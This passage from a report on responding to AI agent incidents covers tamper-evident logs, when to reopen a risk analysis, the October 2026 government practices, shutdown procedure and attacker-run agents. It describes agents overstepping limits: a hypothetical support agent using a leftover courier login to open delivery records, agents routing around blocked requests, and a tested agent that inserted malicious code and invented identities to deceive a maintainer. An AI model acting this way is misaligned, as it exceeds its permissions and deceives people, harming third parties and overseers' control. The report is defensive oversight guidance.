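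A hash chain makes later tampering easier to detect. Each entry gets a fingerprint calculated from its own contents and the previous fingerprint:

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

H is the hash function. If someone changes entry 40, its fingerprint and all the later ones no longer match. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate these fingerprints, so the company has to keep a recent one somewhere else. The chain can't reveal an event that nobody recorded.

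In a readiness checklist, the security training organisation SANS asks whether a company could prove that nobody had tampered with its files, or could only say that it had found no evidence of tampering. A company whose agent can edit the logs can only say that it found no evidence.

### Changes that should reopen the risk analysis

A risk analysis describes an agent at a single point in time. The procurement agent in the agencies' scenario became dangerous partly because nobody reviewed its permissions after launch. Several kinds of change should prompt the owner to review the analysis.

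| Change | Assumption that may no longer hold | First check |
|---|---|---|
| A new model, even under the same product name | The agent asks for help when a rule is unclear | Repeat the short set of test cases |
| A new tool, or a new version of one | No combination of tools can send private data outside | Consider the tool together with each existing one |
| A wider permission | The worst plausible outcome is the same | Work out the blast radius again |
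| A new data source | Only staff can write what the agent reads | Find out who can edit the source |
| A newly connected agent | A person checks the output before anyone uses it | Plant an error and follow it |
| Much more work, or fewer reviewers | Reviewers have time to read each request | Measure how many planted errors they catch |
| An incident or near-miss | The existing controls are reliable | Find out how far the agent got and what stopped it |

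Most changes won't require a new analysis. If the first check finds nothing and the worst plausible outcome is the same, a dated note is probably enough. If the worst plausible outcome has become more serious, the change should wait until someone has rescored the risk.

The owner also has to know about the change. Each time the harness starts, it can compare its model, tools and permissions with an approved list and alert the owner to any difference. This check won't detect a change in who can edit a help page, so regular reviews are still necessary.

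Near-misses are easy to ignore because nothing bad happened. NIST and its co-authors point out that they may reveal weaknesses in controls or in the response process. They can also help the analyst estimate how many failures nobody saw. Suppose tests show that an automated check stops 98% of an agent's attempts to send data outside the company, and the log contains 50 blocked attempts this month. The expected number that got through is:

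50 × 0.02 / 0.98 ≈ 1

This assumes that the real attempts resemble those in the tests. Even if staff never find the missing attempt, 50 in a month are a good reason to ask what the agent is trying to do. Goli similarly wants companies to notice when an agent responds to a blocked request by looking for another route.

### The October 2026 incident practices

Hengesbaugh says many organisations have tested plans for ransomware and stolen data, but few have updated them for AI incidents. The October 2026 document in which NIST, the NSA and CISA defined control incidents also contains ten practices for managing them.

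| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls<br>2. Prepare the organisation and its staff |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity<br>4. Validate and secure the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence<br>6. Limit the harm and stop the agents responsible |
| Recover | 7. Check and improve containment before restarting any agents |
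| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties<br>9. Notify government<br>10. Share information publicly |

The practices are voluntary, and the agencies wrote them mainly for developers that train and evaluate highly capable, or "super intelligence", agents. Hale (2026) notes in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* that they focus particularly on models that are not yet deployed or have reduced safeguards.

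In a press release on 20 October, the NSA (2026) went further and encouraged all organisations that use these systems to adopt the practices. It also defined control incidents more loosely, as significant actions with real-world impacts outside the user's intent. That wording seems to include prompt injection, which the practices exclude, so companies should use the practices' definition when classifying incidents.

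Some of the advice has little relevance to a company that only uses agents. For example, the agencies want organisations to restrict any channel through which an agent could copy its model's weights. An online shop that rents a model from a vendor doesn't hold the weights. But the shop could easily follow the advice to state the limits of each task clearly and route the agent's network traffic through a monitored gateway.

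The agencies also recommend single-use infrastructure where possible, meaning computers that exist for only one task. This makes it harder for an agent to leave something behind for the next agent. But deleting the computer may also delete evidence, so the company has to save the logs first.

The agencies advise organisations to set up severity scoring for incidents and near-misses, but they list severity scores as an area for future work, so for now each organisation probably needs its own scale.

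### An agent that uses a courier's password

Suppose the online shop gives its support agent a tool for looking up parcels on a courier's website. The engineer who installs the tool leaves a courier employee's login in the settings. When an ordinary lookup fails, the agent finds the login and uses it to open the courier's internal delivery records. Because nobody told the agent to do this, it is a control incident for the shop and a cybersecurity incident for the courier.

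| Time | Event | Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 11:00 | The shop adds the tool without reopening the risk analysis | 1 (missed) |
| Tuesday, 14:10 | A lookup fails, and the agent opens the internal records | |
| Tuesday, 15:40 | An alert reports that the agent is using an unfamiliar part of the courier's site | 3 |
| Tuesday, 15:50 | The employee on call shuts the agent down | 2 and 6 |
| Tuesday, 16:20 | Staff save the logs and find the login | 5 |
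| Tuesday, 17:05 | The shop phones the courier, which cancels the login | 8 |
| Wednesday | The shop reports the incident to the national cyber agency | 9 |
| Friday | A manager approves a restart after new tests | 4 and 7 |
| Two weeks later | The shop publishes a short account | 10 |

The shop could have prevented the incident on Monday by checking the tool's settings for credentials. A list of approved websites wouldn't have helped, because the courier's site was already on it. The shop had at least practised a shutdown, so the employee on call knew she could stop the agent without asking a manager. The agencies recommend such drills and advise organisations to work with independent auditors. Johnson reports criticism that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a small group of little-known organisations, including METR and Redwood Research, for this work.

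**Detect.** The alert came 90 minutes after the first intrusion. Before the shutdown, the agent opened 64 delivery records, 25 of them for customers of other shops. It would have opened fewer if the alert had come sooner. Goli describes a real case in which an agent under test at the UK AI Security Institute tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. Monitoring detected unusual data leaving the test system, and the team contained the incident within an hour.

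The monitors need tests as well. Before Friday's restart, the shop's staff could make a harmless connection that should cause an alert, and see whether anyone receives it. If nobody does, they can't infer much about the agent's behavior from the absence of earlier alerts.

It was sensible to contain the agent before the full investigation, because the agent was still opening records. But staff should disconnect the agent's computer instead of wiping it, if that is just as quick. They also have to find out whether the agent copied the addresses or the login into a ticket, where another agent could read them.

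**Recover.** Cancelling the login removes this route but doesn't change how the agent reacts to a failed lookup, so the shop should make a lookup fail in a sandbox and watch what the agent does next. OpenAI's agents reached the internet again soon after testing resumed in July. Johnson reports that the October guidance calls for executives to help decide on pausing and restarting work, once they know the risks. At the shop, the manager who accepted the residual risk could fill this role.

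The shop should call the courier first, because the courier can cancel the login and warn its customers. The shop won't have all the facts when it calls. ClearanceJobs describes separate joint guidance for service providers, which recommends sharing what is known, unknown and under investigation, with frequent updates. The shop could tell the courier when the agent used the login and how many records it opened, and say that it doesn't yet know whether the agent stored any addresses.

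Rules for reporting incidents to government vary by country and industry. In Australia, regulators can't use information that an organisation voluntarily gives the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) about a cyber incident, though the organisation may have separate legal duties to report (ASD, 2026). In the United States, new reporting rules for critical infrastructure were expected soon but still uncertain in September (Poireault, 2026, *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*).

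### Emergency shutdown

When the employee on call stops the support agent, its queued refunds may still go out and its sub-agents may keep running. Goli therefore calls a kill switch "necessary but not sufficient" and recommends a tested procedure that also revokes the agent's credentials and cancels its queued actions. The company has to run the whole procedure in a drill, because a credential may keep working for several minutes after someone revokes it.

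The October practices include a policy that sets out responses to defined situations in advance, with automatic enforcement. For less clear situations, Saul advises teams to consider the cost of doing nothing as well as the cost of isolating a system. A simple rule is to stop the agent if:

p > C / L

Whether to stop an agent after an alert depends on the probability that the alert is real, the cost of an unnecessary shutdown, and the loss that a shutdown would prevent if the alert is real. If an hour's shutdown costs a shop $150 in staff time and would prevent a $5,000 loss if the alert is real, the shop should stop the agent when the probability is above 3%, even if only one alert in 30 is real.

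The shop can rarely know these numbers precisely, but the calculation shows why staff shouldn't wait for proof. This reasoning works less well for an agent that helps run a hospital or a power grid, because stopping the agent can itself hurt people. The shutdown plan for such an agent has to name who or what takes over its work.

### When the agent belongs to an attacker

A company can't use this procedure on an attacker's agent. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (30 November 2026) covers attackers who use AI agents to automate stages of an intrusion. CISA had already responded to numerous such incidents at US federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations.

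According to CISA, the agents let attackers work faster, target more organisations and try more routes, but don't change attackers' techniques or the vulnerabilities they exploit. Most of the advice is therefore ordinary security work, such as installing updates promptly, limiting what can be reached from the internet, and dividing networks so that one compromise doesn't spread.

CISA recommends that an organisation decide in advance who may contain an incident and give those people actions it has already approved and tested, so that they don't have to find a manager while an attacker's agent moves between systems. It also recommends keeping logs on a separate, protected platform and practising how to preserve evidence quickly.

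The speed of these attacks can help defenders. Zorz (2026) reports in *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* that attackers who use these tools give up stealth for speed, and CISA recommends watching for bursts of activity and disabled security tools. Zurier (2026) reports in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* that the FBI promoted its own six-step programme, Countershift, on 1 December.

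| | The company's own agent | An attacker's agent |
|---|---|---|
| How to stop it | Halt it, revoke its credentials and cancel its queue | Close compromised accounts, isolate systems and fix the flaws it uses |
| What may happen next | Sub-agents or other systems continue its work | The attacker returns by another route |
| Evidence available | Its instructions, inputs and tool calls | Mainly the traces it leaves on the company's systems |
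| Typical warning sign | Permitted actions in an unusual pattern | A burst of unfamiliar activity |

A company may not know at first whose agent it is dealing with. Hugging Face had to treat the July intrusion as an attack, although OpenAI could have shut the agents down if it had known. In such a case, contacting the operator may work better than blocking one route after another. If an attacker has taken over the company's own agent, staff have to shut it down and remove the attacker's access, or the attacker may take over its replacement.

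### What the practices offer outside victims

The October document does address victims, although Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that it leaves them dangerously exposed. Practice 8 covers coordination with affected parties, and under practice 2 the agencies advise organisations to create channels through which affected third parties can send reports and information. Notifying government and publishing information could also help other victims indirectly.

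These provisions would have worked fairly well in the courier's case because the shop noticed the intrusion and knew whom to call. If the shop hadn't noticed, the courier could have used the reporting channel, but only after working out that the agent belonged to the shop. In July, a reporting channel at OpenAI would have been little use to Hugging Face until Hugging Face had reason to suspect OpenAI.

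The criticism is stronger on what victims can rely on, because voluntary practices give them no right to hear about an incident by a certain date. The 12-week delay in Australia came before the practices were published, so it isn't evidence that they fail. But unless a law or contract required faster notice, another operator could take just as long without breaching any duty.

An organisation that could be harmed by someone else's agent needs its own response plan. CISA's advice helps it defend its systems, whoever runs the agent. SANS also suggests planning for a breach caused by a vendor's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what the organisation owes its customers. The courier, for example, should ask the shop for the exact times, the log entries about the courier's systems, and a list of any data that the agent stored.

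After its May workshop on AI incidents, NIST listed coordination among model developers, deployers and users as future work, so their responsibilities may become clearer. But a victim may belong to none of these groups, like the courier in this example.
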